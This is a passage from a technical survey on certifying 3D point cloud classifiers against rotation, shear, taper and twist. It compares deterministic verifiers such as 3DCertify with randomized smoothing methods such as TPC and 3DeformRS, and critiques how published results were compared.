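These are shares of points, so they are not comparable with the shares of objects certified for classification. Each object has 64 points, and all of them must be certified to guarantee that a whole airplane is labelled correctly. If the 4.4% of points that Taylor3D failed to certify at ±10° were scattered independently, only about 6% of objects would be fully certified. The failures more likely cluster in a few difficult objects or along the borders between parts, which would make that share higher, but the paper does not report it. The rotations are also only about the vertical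 axis and no more than ±10°.

### Results since 2021

As of late 2026, no later deterministic certificates for rotation, shear, taper or twist of point clouds seem to have appeared. The closest thing to an independent check is a rerun by Pérez and colleagues, who got 96% for z-rotations of ±60° with 3DCertify on its own network. They used 3DCertify as a baseline for a statistical method and said it required an impractical amount of computation.

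Later deterministic work on point clouds, such as *3DVerifier* and MaxLin, certifies shifts of individual points. Those certificates cover small shears, tapers and twists as well as small rotations. In a cloud of radius 1, a shear by θ moves a coordinate by at most θ. A taper or twist by θ (in radians for the twist) moves a coordinate by at most θ/2, because a point's height times its distance from the axis is at most 1/2.

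*3DVerifier* certified an average shift of 0.0051 on the nine-layer network without T-Nets, which covers shears of about ±0.005, tapers of about ±0.01 and twists of about ±0.6°. 3DCertify's direct bounds reached ±0.02 for shearing, ±0.1 for tapering and ±10° for twisting, in a single cell, for at least three quarters of the objects. The shift certificate covers smaller transformations because it must hold for every way of moving 64 points separately, while a twist has one parameter. Faster shift verifiers would help with transformations mainly if combined with input bounds like Taylor3D's, which no published experiment seems to have done.

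## Statistical certificates from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly transformed copies of an object and takes a vote, so it needs only the network's labels. It computes no bounds inside the network, so a loose relaxation at the max pool can't weaken the result. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed the standard version in 2019 for images, adding random noise to the pixels. In 2022, Chu and colleagues adapted it to transformed point clouds with TPC, and Pérez and colleagues did so with 3DeformRS.

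### Voting over random angles

Take a chair and a z-rotation. Smoothing draws an angle from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, turns the chair by that angle and records the network's label. The smoothed classifier returns the label that has the highest probability over all such draws. Write pA for that probability and pB for the probability of the runner-up. If someone turns the chair by α before the classifier receives it, the label stays the same as long as

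|α| < σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With pA = 0.99, pB = 0.01 and σ = 10°, the radius is 5° × 4.65, or about 23°.

The formula works because rotations about one axis add. An attack of α turns a random angle ε into α + ε, which slides the bell curve of random angles sideways without changing the network's label at each angle. For a rightward slide, the worst network outputs "chair" at every angle below 23.3° and another label at every angle above, so the slide only moves draws from "chair" to the other label. After an attack of 20°, 63% of the draws still fall below 23.3°, and after an attack of 23.3° the two labels tie. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about hypothesis tests, shows that no other network with the same pA does worse.

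A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same majority, but it also makes that majority harder to reach. If a network recognises a cup only within 20° of one orientation, "cup" gets 95% of the votes under noise with σ = 10° and 22% with σ = 73°. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists this shrinking of class regions as an open issue for smoothing in general.

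According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly when the underlying network has not been trained to handle the noise, and the usual remedy is to add the same noise during training. Chu and colleagues trained their PointNets on transformed objects and added a term to the training objective that favours consistent predictions across randomly transformed copies of the same object.

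### Estimating the votes, and what 99.9% covers

Nobody can compute pA exactly, since it is an average over infinitely many angles. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) describes the standard procedure for estimating it. The candidate label is the most frequent one in a small batch of random draws. The procedure then counts how often that label comes up in a separate, larger batch and uses a Clopper–Pearson interval (a standard confidence interval for proportions) to convert the count into a lower bound on pA. Using the same batch for both steps would bias the estimate, because the winning label's frequency in that batch tends to exceed its true probability.

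Chu and colleagues follow the convention of setting pB to 1 − pA, the largest value it could have, which reduces the radius to σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). For additive transformations they use 1,000 draws and a confidence level of 99.9%. With σ = 10°, that gives:

| Votes for the top label, out of 1,000 | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 24.6° |
| 990 | 0.976 | 19.8° |
| 900 | 0.867 | 11.1° |
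| 600 | 0.551 | 1.3° |
| 549 or fewer | below 0.5 | none |

With 1,000 draws, even a unanimous vote shows only that pA is above 0.993, so the radius can't exceed 2.46σ. Certifying z-rotations of ±180° then requires a σ of at least 73°. Using 10,000 draws would raise the limit only to 3.2σ. The convention for pB also prevents some certificates. An object with 45% of its votes for "chair", 30% for "stool" and 25% for "bench" gets no certificate, although "chair" has a clear lead.

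The 99.9% refers to the random draws made during certification. For each object, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the sample overestimated pA and so produced too large a radius. Among 1,000 certified objects, at most one certificate is expected to rest on an overestimate, and it may still hold because few networks behave like the worst case.

The certificate holds for an ideal smoothed classifier with exact probabilities, but any real prediction has to estimate them again from samples. If an attacker rotates the object with 990 votes by 19.5°, the guaranteed share of votes for the right label falls to 51%, and 1,000 draws can't reliably tell 51% from a tie. The prediction procedure that Fischer and colleagues describe abstains in such cases. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can therefore sometimes cause an abstention, but only very rarely a wrong label.

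### Which transformations add

Shear and twist are additive for the same reason as z-rotation. Two twists in a row turn a point at height z by (θ₁ + θ₂)z. For the two parameters of a shear, the certificate limits the square root of θ₁² + θ₂². A twist combined with a z-rotation is additive as well, because both turn points about the same axis. Each of the two parameters can have its own noise level, and the condition becomes

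√((α₁/σ₁)² + (α₂/σ₂)²) < ½ (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

(The corollary in the main text of the TPC paper has an extra σ on the right-hand side. The general version in its appendix does not.)

Chu and colleagues call a set of transformations composable if applying any two in sequence gives another in the set. General rotations are composable but not additive, because combining rotations about different axes doesn't add their angles. An attack therefore distorts the distribution of the random rotations instead of shifting it, so the simple formula no longer applies. A more general theorem from TSS, a 2021 smoothing method for images, still applies in principle, but it requires the distorted distribution, which is too complicated to use for rotations.

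Tapers aren't even composable. Two tapers of 0.5 scale a horizontal slice by (1 + 0.5z)² = 1 + z + 0.25z², and no single taper produces the z² term. But shifting each point separately can turn any taper of an object into any other. These shifts are additive, since applying two in a row is the same as applying their sum. Chu and colleagues use this to certify both tapers and general rotations.

### Noise on the coordinates

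For these transformations, TPC adds independent normal noise to every coordinate of the cloud. The same formula then gives an ℓ2 radius, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate shifts over all points. With 64 points, a radius of 0.1 allows a single point to move by 0.1, or all of them to move by 0.0125 each.

A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.1 guarantees robustness only to small rotations. Rotating the cloud by θ radians moves a point at distance r from the centre by at most θr, so the total ℓ2 displacement is at most θ times the ℓ2 norm of the cloud. For 64 points inside a unit sphere, that norm is at most 8, so the radius is guaranteed to cover rotations of up to 0.0125 radians, or 0.72°.

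To cover a range of 10°, TPC samples many rotations from the range, applies each to the object and certifies every rotated copy against small changes in its coordinates. It certifies the whole range if all the copies get the same label and every rotation in the range is close enough to a sampled one. This resembles splitting, but each cell requires thousands of runs of the network instead of one run of a verifier.

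How close is close enough depends on the spacing of the samples. Suppose every axis lies within an angle ε of a sampled axis, every rotation angle lies within δ of a sampled angle, and R is the largest rotation to certify. Chu and colleagues prove that the turn from any rotation in the range to its nearest sample is at most

π · √(δ²/4 + ε²R²/8).

The sampling scheme takes M angles and about 4πM² axes, or about 4πM³ rotations, which gives δ = R/(2M) and ε = √2/(2M). Both terms under the root then equal R²/(16M²), and the bound becomes √2·π·R/(4M), or about 1.11R/M. The last formula of the proof appears to have √(2π) where the constant should be √2·π. This may be a typesetting error, but √(2π) would make the bound 1.77 times too small, and sampling planned with it would use less than a fifth of the rotations needed.

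With R = 10° (0.1745 radians), the turn must be at most 0.0125 radians, so M must be at least 15.5. Rounding up to 16 gives about 51,000 rotations. Chu and colleagues use a tighter inequality in practice, which would lower M to 14 and the number of rotations to about 34,000. The table applies each transformation's formulas to the same case of 64 points and an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, with general rotations at M = 16 and 24.

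| Transformation | Range | Sampled transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Taper | ±0.5 | 21 |
| z-rotation, taper | ±1°, ±0.2 | about 40 |
| z-rotation, taper, twist | ±1°, ±0.2, ±20° | about 2,700 |
| General rotation | 10° | about 51,000 |
| General rotation | 15° | about 174,000 |

Tapers need few samples because they have one parameter and move each point by at most half the change in that parameter. General rotations need many samples because the count grows with the cube of R. It also grows with the cube of the cloud's norm, so certifying 10° for 1,024 points at the same ℓ2 radius would take about three million rotations.

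The certificate for the range fails if any of the sampled certificates is wrong, so Chu and colleagues divide the 0.1% chance of error among them. With 51,000 rotations, each certificate can have at most a 2 in 100 million chance of being wrong. This stricter limit reduces the radius only slightly. With 10,000 noise samples for each rotation, a unanimous vote gives a radius of 2.92σ, compared with 3.2σ for a single certificate at 99.9% confidence.

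The number of network runs is the larger burden. Certifying one object takes about 510 million runs, 10,000 for each of 51,000 rotations. Chu and colleagues report an average inference time per object of 9.56 milliseconds for general rotation and 3.12 milliseconds for z-rotation, with all transformations processed in batches. These times can't include certification at this scale, and the paper doesn't report certification time separately.

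Linear transformations get a method of their own. Here an attack multiplies every point by I + A, where I is the identity matrix, and the certificate limits the Frobenius norm of A, the root of the sum of its squared entries. TPC smooths over random matrices. Applying an attack first distorts this noise, but in a way that Chu and colleagues can bound, and they get the radius

σD/(2 + σD), with D = Φ⁻¹(p̃A) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p̃A),

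where p̃A is pA after a deduction for the distortion. Without any distortion, the radius would be σD/2.

### What TPC certified

Chu and colleagues tested TPC on a fixed random subset of ModelNet40's test objects, using PointNets with 64 points. The certified accuracies in 2022 were:

| Transformation | Noise applied to | Certified accuracy by range |
|---|---|---|
| z-rotation | angle | ±20°: 84.2%, ±60°: 83.8%, ±180°: 81.3% |
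| Shear | two parameters | 0.03: 83.4%, 0.1: 82.2%, 0.2: 77.7% |
| Twist | angle | ±20°: 83.8%, ±60°: 80.1%, ±180°: 64.3% |
| Taper | coordinates | ±0.1: 78.1%, ±0.2: 76.5%, ±0.5: 66.0% |
| General rotation | coordinates | 5°: 78.5%, 10°: 69.2%, 15°: 55.5% |
| Linear | matrix entries | 0.1: 74.0%, 0.2: 59.9% |

A z-rotation range of ±180° covers every orientation about the vertical axis, and accuracy is only about three points lower than at ±20°. The network was trained on objects at all these angles, so wide rotation noise doesn't produce unfamiliar inputs. Twisting by ±180°, however, turns the top of an object by up to half a circle relative to its middle, which changes the shape of most real objects.

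Noise on the coordinates seems to reduce accuracy more than noise on the angle, since it blurs the object's surface. At its narrowest range, taper reaches 78.1%, six points below z-rotation. Combinations of transformations show the same difference. A twist of ±20° with a z-rotation of ±1° needs noise only on the angles and reaches 78.9%, and widening the ranges to ±50° and ±5° lowers this by two points. A taper of ±0.2 with a z-rotation of ±1° reaches 72.9%, and adding a twist of ±20° lowers this to 63.1%.

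The taper results also suggest how much the noise itself lowers accuracy. At ±0.5, the certified ratio is 91.2% and the certified accuracy is 66.0%. Chu and colleagues' ratio includes every object certified to keep its label, whether or not the label is right, so about a quarter of the test objects are certified with a wrong label. If they had instead computed the ratio only over correctly classified objects, as Lorenz and colleagues did, these figures would imply that the smoothed network classifies just 72% of objects correctly before any attack.

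Each linear certificate covers many transformations at once. A rotation by θ about any axis differs from the identity by a matrix of norm 2√2·sin(θ/2), so a radius of 0.2 covers all rotations up to 8.1°, all shears up to 0.2 and many stretches. The certified accuracy of 59.9% is therefore lower than for general rotations up to 10° alone (69.2%) or shears up to 0.2 alone (77.7%). The linear certificates don't cover twists and tapers, which are not linear.

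Larger clouds tended to get higher certified accuracies. For z-rotations of ±180°, accuracy rose from 73.6% with 16 points to 81.3% with 64 and 84.6% with 512, then fell to 83.8% with 1,024. Chu and colleagues explain that larger PointNets classify more accurately and give the winning class a higher probability after smoothing. The certificate itself doesn't get looser as points are added, at least when the noise applies to the angle.

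With noise on the coordinates, the effect of cloud size depends on how the perturbation is bounded. For an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, certified accuracy rose from 61.9% with 16 points to 70.8% with 64 and 77.3% with 256. But a fixed ℓ2 radius allows less movement per point in a larger cloud. This radius is guaranteed to cover rotations of up to 1.4° with 16 points, but only 0.36° with 256. When each coordinate can shift by up to 0.01, which keeps the allowance per point the same, certified accuracy falls from 70.9% to 64.4% and then 47.0% over the same three sizes. The published results on cloud size include no general rotations, so it's an open question whether certified accuracy against them would rise or fall as clouds grow.

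Since the method uses only the classifier's predicted labels, it works on any architecture. On CurveNet, certified accuracy was 85.4% for z-rotations of ±180°, 87.8% for shears of 0.2 and 88.6% for tapers of ±0.2. The largest gain over PointNet was for twists of ±180°, where certified accuracy rose from 64.3% to 86.2%. Much of PointNet's weakness under twisting therefore comes from the network rather than the transformation.

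### 3DeformRS and its average radii

Pérez and colleagues used smoothing to certify and compare PointNet, CurveNet, PointNet++ (which pools features within local neighbourhoods) and DGCNN (which links each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph). They used clouds of 1,024 points from ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, with 1,000 samples per certificate and a 0.1% chance of error.

For most deformations, 3DeformRS uses normal noise and the same formula as TPC. For rotations, it draws each angle uniformly between −λ and λ, and the certificate becomes

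|α| + |β| + |γ| ≤ λ(pA − pB).

For one angle, shifting the range by α replaces a share α/(2λ) of the angles with new ones. At worst, the leading label loses that share of the votes and the runner-up gains it, so the leading label still wins as long as α is below λ(pA − pB). With λ = 10°, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 9.8°.

At λ = 180°, uniform noise covers the full circle of angles. Rotating the input about the z-axis shifts these angles, but they still cover the circle uniformly, so the exact vote is invariant to z-rotation, whatever the size of the majority. The formula does not account for this and still requires a nearly unanimous vote to certify anything close to 180°.

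Pérez and colleagues summarise each network by its average certified radius. The values for rotation and twist angles appear to be in radians.

| Network and dataset | z-rotation | x and z | x, y and z | Shear | Twist | Taper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 2.64 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 2.48 | 0.50 |
| PointNet++, ModelNet40 | 1.45 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.66 | 0.81 |
| DGCNN, ModelNet40 | 1.29 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 1.78 | 0.90 |
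| CurveNet, ModelNet40 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 1.51 | 1.09 |
| PointNet, ScanObjectNN | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

PointNet's average certified radius for z-rotation is 2.64 radians, or 151°. The usual average counts misclassified objects as zero, and PointNet classifies 85.94% of ModelNet40 correctly, so 2.64 is close to the maximum of 2.70, which would require certifying every correctly classified object to 180°. For rotation about all three axes, its average is 0.21 radians, or 12°. This radius limits the sum of the three angles, so if all three are equal, each can be at most 4°.

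Training explains much of the difference between the networks. The ModelNet40 version of PointNet was trained with random z-rotations. It leads on z-rotation and twist but comes last on all the other deformations in the table. The ScanObjectNN version had no such training, and its radius for z-rotation is 0.30. In a separate experiment, Pérez and colleagues trained PointNet++ and DGCNN on randomly deformed objects. This greatly increased certified accuracy for the deformation used in training and sometimes for others. For example, training on twists also helped against rotations. Ordinary accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points.

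The choice of confidence level hardly affects the certified radius. Pérez and colleagues tried error probabilities of 1%, 0.01% and 0.001%, and the average radius for three-axis rotation stayed near 0.22. This is because, with 1,000 samples and uniform noise, lowering the error probability from 1% to 0.001% reduces the radius for a unanimous vote by only about 1.4%.

The choice of σ or λ matters more, and it weakens these numbers. Pérez and colleagues don't know in advance which noise level gives each object the largest radius, so they certify each object at several levels (up to 18 in one experiment) and keep the best result. Testing 18 levels at a 0.1% chance of error each raises the chance of an error to as much as 1.8% per object. A more serious problem is that each noise level defines a different smoothed classifier. Someone who receives a rotated chair doesn't know which level was best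 for the original, and a level chosen again for the rotated chair may differ. The averages are therefore best read as a measure of each network's potential, and there may be no single smoothed classifier that achieves them.

For z-rotation, each noise level took about 40 seconds on a CPU and about 7.5 seconds on a GPU. The time doesn't depend on the range.

### A shifted parameter is not always a moved object

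The classifier in 3DeformRS averages the network's answers over transformations with parameters φ + ε, where ε is random, and the theorem guarantees the same label when φ changes to φ + δ. An attacker, however, transforms the object by δ first, and the classifier then applies its own random transformation ε to the result. The guarantee covers the attack only if applying δ and then ε is the same as applying δ + ε once, that is, if the transformation is additive.

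Five of the ten deformations that Pérez and colleagues certify satisfy this: z-rotation, shear, twist, translation and independent noise on every point. The five that do not are rotation about x and z, rotation about all three axes, taper, and affine transformations (any linear map) with and without translation.

Pérez and colleagues write that certifying the parameters is equivalent to certifying the input, because point cloud networks use only the locations of points. They show the equivalence for the case in which every coordinate has its own parameter. That case is additive, so the proof doesn't cover the others. The appendix lists the formulas for each deformation, more curves and running times, but gives no argument for non-additive transformations.

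The error grows with the product of the attack and the noise. If the attacker turns the object by 12° about z and the random rotation is 12° about x, which is about the scale of PointNet's average radius for three axes, applying the rotations in sequence gives an orientation about 2.5° away from the one obtained by treating them as a single set of Euler angles. For a taper of 0.5 followed by random noise of 0.5, the neglected z² term moves a point by up to 0.096. Neither error is huge, but a guarantee has to account for them.

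For affine transformations without translation, TPC's formula indicates the size of the correction. If the formula for additive transformations gives a radius r, the corrected radius is at most r/(1 + r). CurveNet's average of 0.26 would fall to at most 0.21 and PointNet's 0.13 to at most 0.115, before the further deduction that Chu and colleagues make from pA. The ranking of the networks would probably stay the same after these corrections. Still, the radii for the five non-additive deformations are estimates, not certificates that guarantee robustness to a transformed input.

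### Labelling parts

Part segmentation makes the statistics harder because every point needs its own guarantee. With a 0.1% chance of error per point, the chance that at least one of 64 points has a faulty certificate can reach 6.4%. For 1,024 points, this simple bound exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative.

Fischer and colleagues consider two obvious approaches, both of which fail because of unstable points. The first treats the complete labelling of the object as one class, but a change in a single point's label changes the class, so no labelling gets a majority. The second certifies each point separately and takes the smallest radius, so one unstable point reduces the radius for all of them.

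Their algorithm labels a point only if a statistical test shows that its top label has a probability above a threshold τ of at least 0.5. Otherwise, it abstains on that point. All labelled points share the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(τ), which is 6.7° for z-rotation with σ = 10° and τ = 0.75. Raising τ to 0.9 increases the radius to 12.8° but leaves more points unlabelled, most likely where two parts meet. The algorithm adjusts the tests to keep the chance of even one wrong certificate across the whole object below a chosen level. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) builds on this algorithm for images.

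Fischer and colleagues' work predates TPC and, according to Chu and colleagues, covers only ℓ2 displacements and rotations about a fixed axis. TPC extends certified part segmentation to shear and twist. On ShapeNet with 64 points, TPC certified the correct label for 87.8% of points under z-rotations of ±5°, 86.1% under ±10° and 70.8% under ±180°. The share was 86.1% for shears of 0.2 and 74.5% for twists of ±180°. These figures don't need the joint correction because they are shares of points, not of whole objects.

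### Smoothing since 2022

No newer smoothing certificate for rotation, shear, taper or twist of point clouds seems to have appeared as of late 2026. The 2025 review mentioned above lists 3DeformRS as an example of smoothing on point clouds, alongside an invariance-aware certificate and PointGuard, which certifies against attackers who add, delete or modify a limited number of points.

The closest recent work, *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025), concerns displacements. Its method, FreqCert, replaces random noise with a vote among parts of the cloud. It links neighbouring points into a graph and separates the shape into components that vary slowly or quickly across that graph, much as Fourier analysis splits a sound into low and high tones. Each point has one frequency at which it responds most strongly. FreqCert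 forms 32 overlapping frequency bands, samples 128 points for each, classifies the 32 smaller clouds separately and returns the majority label.

On ModelNet40, FreqCert certified some objects up to a total displacement of 0.12. For 1,024 points in a unit sphere, this guarantees robustness to rotations of only about 0.2°, so the certificate is almost no use against rotation.

Its theorems also seem incomplete. They bound how far the points can move before some change frequency bands. Up to that limit, according to the theorems, the smaller clouds keep their labels. But points can move without leaving their bands, and the network may label the resulting clouds differently. The main text doesn't explain what rules this out.

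Zhou and colleagues describe FreqCert as the first certification framework for point clouds under ℓ2 displacements, but Fischer and colleagues and Chu and colleagues had already certified such displacements. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, randomized smoothing certifies nothing beyond a radius of 0.02, whereas Chu and colleagues had reported 77.3% certified accuracy at 0.1 for clouds of 256 points. The gap is too large to come from the different cloud sizes. A more likely cause is the noise level Zhou and colleagues chose for the baseline, 0.5 per coordinate, which moves a point by 0.8 on average in an object of radius 1 and leaves little of the shape. Pérez and colleagues tried several noise levels and got an average certified radius of 0.09 for PointNet on clouds of 1,024 points, without training it on noisy coordinates.

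Other recent work smooths over changes of viewpoint without proving anything about them. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) classifies radar images by averaging over synthesized views of the same target. With the same number of classifier runs, this resisted attacks substantially better than randomized smoothing and also improved accuracy on unattacked images. A point cloud version would be simpler in one respect, because rotating a cloud needs no image generator. A certificate, however, would require the generated views to combine in a known way with the attacker's change of viewpoint, as rotations about a single axis do.

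## Comparing certified accuracies across methods

*TPC* gives the best-known comparison of the two approaches in its abstract, reporting a certified accuracy of 83.8% for its smoothed classifier and 20.3% for 3DCertify on twists within ±20°. Smoothing probably does better on twists, but much of this gap comes from differences in how the two teams ran their experiments.

### From certified ratio to certified accuracy

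The 20.3% is a conversion by Chu and colleagues. Lorenz and colleagues report a certified ratio of 23.9%, which is 22 of the 92 objects that their network seems to have classified correctly. Chu and colleagues multiplied this ratio by the network's ordinary accuracy. They don't state that accuracy, but their converted figures imply about 84.6%, and 0.846 × 23.9% is 20.2%, close to the published 20.3%. For clouds of other sizes, the implied accuracy ranges from 77.3% at 16 points to 87.1% at 1,024, so Chu and colleagues seem to have used a separate value for each network.

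Lorenz and colleagues tested 100 objects, so if 3DCertify certified 22 of them with the right label, its certified accuracy is 22%. The table gives both versions, using the DeepG3D results, next to TPC's figures for the same nominal ranges.

| Transformation | Range | 3DCertify's cells | 3DCertify, converted | 3DCertify, own 100 objects | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-rotation | ±20° | 20 | 81.8% | 89% | 84.2% |
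| z-rotation | ±60° | 60 | 81.0% | 88% | 83.8% |
| ZYX-rotation | ±2° | 8 | 61.6% | 67% | 81.4% |
| ZYX-rotation | ±5° | 125 | 49.6% | 54% | 69.2% |
| Shear | 0.03 | probably 1 | 59.8% | 65% | 83.4% |
| Taper | ±0.1 | probably 1 | 69.0% | 75% | 78.1% |
| Taper | ±0.2 | probably 1 | 23.9% | 26% | 76.5% |
| Twist | ±20° | probably 1 | 20.3% | 22% | 83.8% |
| z-rotation, taper, twist | ±1°, ±0.2, ±20° | probably 1 | 4.6% | 5% | 63.1% |

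The converted figures are probably closer to what 3DCertify would achieve on the whole test set, because the 100 objects look easier than average. The 92 correct answers are about two standard errors above 84.6%. TPC's figures come from a different sample. Chu and colleagues don't give its size, but most of their percentages match whole numbers of objects out of 247, a tenth of the ModelNet40 test set.

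For z-rotation, which method does better depends on how 3DCertify's results are converted. At ±60°, TPC's 83.8% is higher than 3DCertify's converted 81.0% but lower than the 88% from a direct count. The standard error is about two points for TPC and three for the direct count, so the two methods are effectively tied. Part segmentation under z-rotations of ±5° is just as close, with TPC certifying 87.8% of points and 3DCertify 85.7% after a similar conversion. Most of the other gaps are too large for the conversion to change which method is ahead.

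Chu and colleagues also compare certified ratios, which for twisting are 100.0% against 23.9%. These figures are harder to compare because the two teams define the ratio differently.

### Splitting and training

The widest gaps in the table are in rows where 3DCertify seems to have covered the whole range with one cell. If it had split the ±20° twist into two cells, and each had passed for 70 of the 92 objects, as the equally wide ±10° range did, between 48 and 70 objects would have passed both, depending on how much the failures overlapped. TPC's lead would then shrink from about 62 percentage points to between 14 and 36. This estimate may slightly favour 3DCertify, because each cell would be centred on an object already twisted by 10°, but using more than two cells would probably certify more objects.

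The two teams also trained their networks differently. Chu and colleagues trained a separate base network for each transformation, while 3DCertify used one PointNet trained with only random z-rotations. TPC's column therefore gives results for several classifiers, and someone who needs robustness to both twisting and shearing can't assume that one of them achieves both figures.

Training is probably not the main reason for the gaps on twist and shear. Pérez and colleagues smoothed a 1,024-point PointNet trained only with z-rotations. Its average certified radius was 2.48 radians (142°) for twist and 0.42 for shear, far beyond the ranges at which 3DCertify failed to certify many objects. These averages overstate what a single smoothed classifier achieves, and smoothing may itself add some robustness. They still suggest that loose bounds cause many of 3DCertify's failures.

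For three-axis rotations, training probably matters more. The same smoothed PointNet had an average radius of only about 12° for the three angles combined. 3DCertify had already split the ±5° range into 125 cells, so a lack of splitting doesn't explain its lower result. TPC as a complete system leads 3DCertify by 15 to 20 points, but this doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the proof method and how much from training on general rotations.

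### Unequal ranges

Several rows use the same number for different parameter ranges. For shear, 3DCertify lets each of the two parameters vary independently within ±0.03, which gives a square whose corners are 0.042 from zero. TPC's 0.03 is an ℓ2 radius, so it covers a disc inside that square with 79% of its area. The comparison at 0.03 therefore favours TPC. However, TPC's certified accuracy is still 82.2% at a radius of 0.1, where the disc contains the whole square, so it remains ahead of 3DCertify's 59.8% or 65%.

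The same check works for tapers. At ±0.1, 3DCertify's two-parameter formula covers TPC's one-parameter tapers from −0.1 to 0.105. TPC certifies 76.5% at ±0.2, a range that includes all of these tapers, compared with 69.0% or 75% for 3DCertify. The difference is small enough that a few extra cells might reverse the order. At ±0.2, 3DCertify's range extends to 0.22, which is within the ±0.5 range where TPC certifies 66.0%. 3DCertify's 23.9% or 26% is still much lower, although 3DCertify again seems to have used a single cell.

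For three-axis rotations, the mismatch favours 3DCertify, because TPC's 69.2% for the ±5° box is its result for the larger 10° ball.

### Larger clouds and other networks

Chu and colleagues also compared the methods on larger clouds, for z-rotations of ±3°:

| Points | 128 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPC | 87.4% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| 3DCertify, converted, without splitting | 69.4% | 42.8% | 32.3% |

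Splitting would help 3DCertify here too. At 64 points, its certified ratio was 93.5% without splitting, and Pérez and colleagues got 99% when they reran it with 2° cells. Nobody seems to have published the same test at 1,024 points. Splitting would probably close some of the 58-percentage-point gap, but smoothing has a real advantage on large clouds, where 3DCertify's bounds loosen at the max pool.

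That advantage depends on the transformation and the task. When every coordinate can shift independently by up to 0.01, TPC's certified accuracy is 64.4% at 64 points and 47.0% at 256, while 3DCertify reaches 70.9% and 67.0% on networks with provable training. Chu and colleagues cite a proof that no smoothing method can certify useful accuracy for per-coordinate shifts much larger than about 1/√N, where N is the number of points. In part segmentation with z-rotations of ±5°, 3DCertify certifies 96.5% of correctly labelled points on clouds of 64 points and still certifies 95.5% on clouds of 1,024.

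Smoothing can also certify networks that current verifiers can't. According to *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023), 3DVerifier cannot prove robustness for DGCNN or other point cloud architectures. The same paper used smoothing to certify DGCNN against point displacements, with certified accuracies up to 6.3 percentage points higher than PointNet's.

Relaxation methods do not always give worse results than smoothing on point clouds. The methods tie on z-rotation, and 3DCertify, a relaxation method, does better on per-coordinate shifts. Later work sometimes overgeneralizes, as when *General Lipschitz* (2023), a paper on smoothing against input transformations, describes it as known that relaxation gives worse results.

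### "Three times larger and twenty times faster"

*3DeformRS* separately claims in its abstract that, for a 3° z-rotation of 1,024-point clouds, its certificate is 3 times larger and 20 times faster than previous work (3DCertify).

At the same 3°, 3DeformRS certified 100% of the correctly classified objects, 2.7 times the 37.1% that 3DCertify certified. Lorenz and colleagues published the 37.1% figure, which they obtained without splitting the angle range into smaller cells. At 64 points, 3DeformRS certified 97.8%, slightly less than the 99% that 3DCertify reached with 2° cells.

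The 20-fold speedup is for 10° rotations of 64-point clouds, with both methods running on a CPU. 3DCertify took about 89,000 seconds, and Pérez and colleagues estimate that 3DeformRS takes about 4,000, assuming 100 noise levels at 40 seconds each. For 1° rotations, the same calculation gives a speedup of about 3 times. The main text describes these as z-rotations, but the appendix lists the 3DCertify times under x and y. The only 3DCertify time it lists for z is 32,832 seconds at 3°, which makes 3DeformRS about 8 times faster. The paper gives no 3DCertify time for 1,024 points, so it doesn't directly support a 20-fold speedup in the setting named in the abstract.

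This estimate is conservative because it assumes 100 noise levels. Pérez and colleagues tried at most 18 in the comparison, which would take about 720 seconds, or 1/46 of the time of 3DCertify's 3° run. Their method is therefore faster, although its certificates depend on a noise level chosen for each object.

In other respects, this is the cleanest comparison available. Both methods used the same pretrained weights, and Pérez and colleagues compared them only on one-parameter transformations, which avoids the problem of unequal ranges.

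### What each guarantee costs

TPC's 99.9% confidence level has almost no effect on these comparisons. A much more important difference is that TPC certifies a smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each prediction, while 3DCertify certifies the original network, which runs once. Chu and colleagues call this computation a drawback of smoothing, although their longest average inference time, for taper, is only 10.61 milliseconds per object.

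The comparison also depends on speed if a system needs a certificate for every object it processes. For z-rotations of ±60°, 3DCertify would take about an hour per object, while smoothing needs only about 1,000 runs of the network. For general rotations, smoothing can need hundreds of millions of runs, and nobody has shown that it is faster than 3DCertify.

### What a fair comparison would report

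A fair comparison would use the same test objects for both methods, ideally several hundred or more, and report:

- ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy, counted directly on those objects;
- results for both methods on the same base network, and separately for the best network that each method can train;
- the exact set of transformations, with the same formula and the same shape of parameter range for both methods;
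- the number of cells for 3DCertify, and the number of samples and the noise level for smoothing, with the noise level fixed before testing;
- results at 64 and 1,024 points, with splitting at both sizes;
- the time per certificate and per later prediction, on stated hardware.

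## Classifiers that are invariant to rotation by construction

If a network's output cannot depend on an object's orientation, one short proof covers every object and every rotation, with no random sampling or search over angles.

### The proof

Suppose a classifier receives no coordinates, only the distances and angles between points. Let R be the matrix of any 3D rotation. Rotation matrices satisfy RᵀR = I, so for any two vectors u and v,

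(Ru)·(Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u·v.

Dot products therefore stay the same when the object turns. The distance between points p and q is the square root of (p − q)·(p − q), and the cosine of an angle is a dot product divided by two lengths, so distances and angles stay the same too. Write D(P) for the list of all of them and h for the rest of the classifier. Then

N(RP) = h(D(RP)) = h(D(P)) = N(P).

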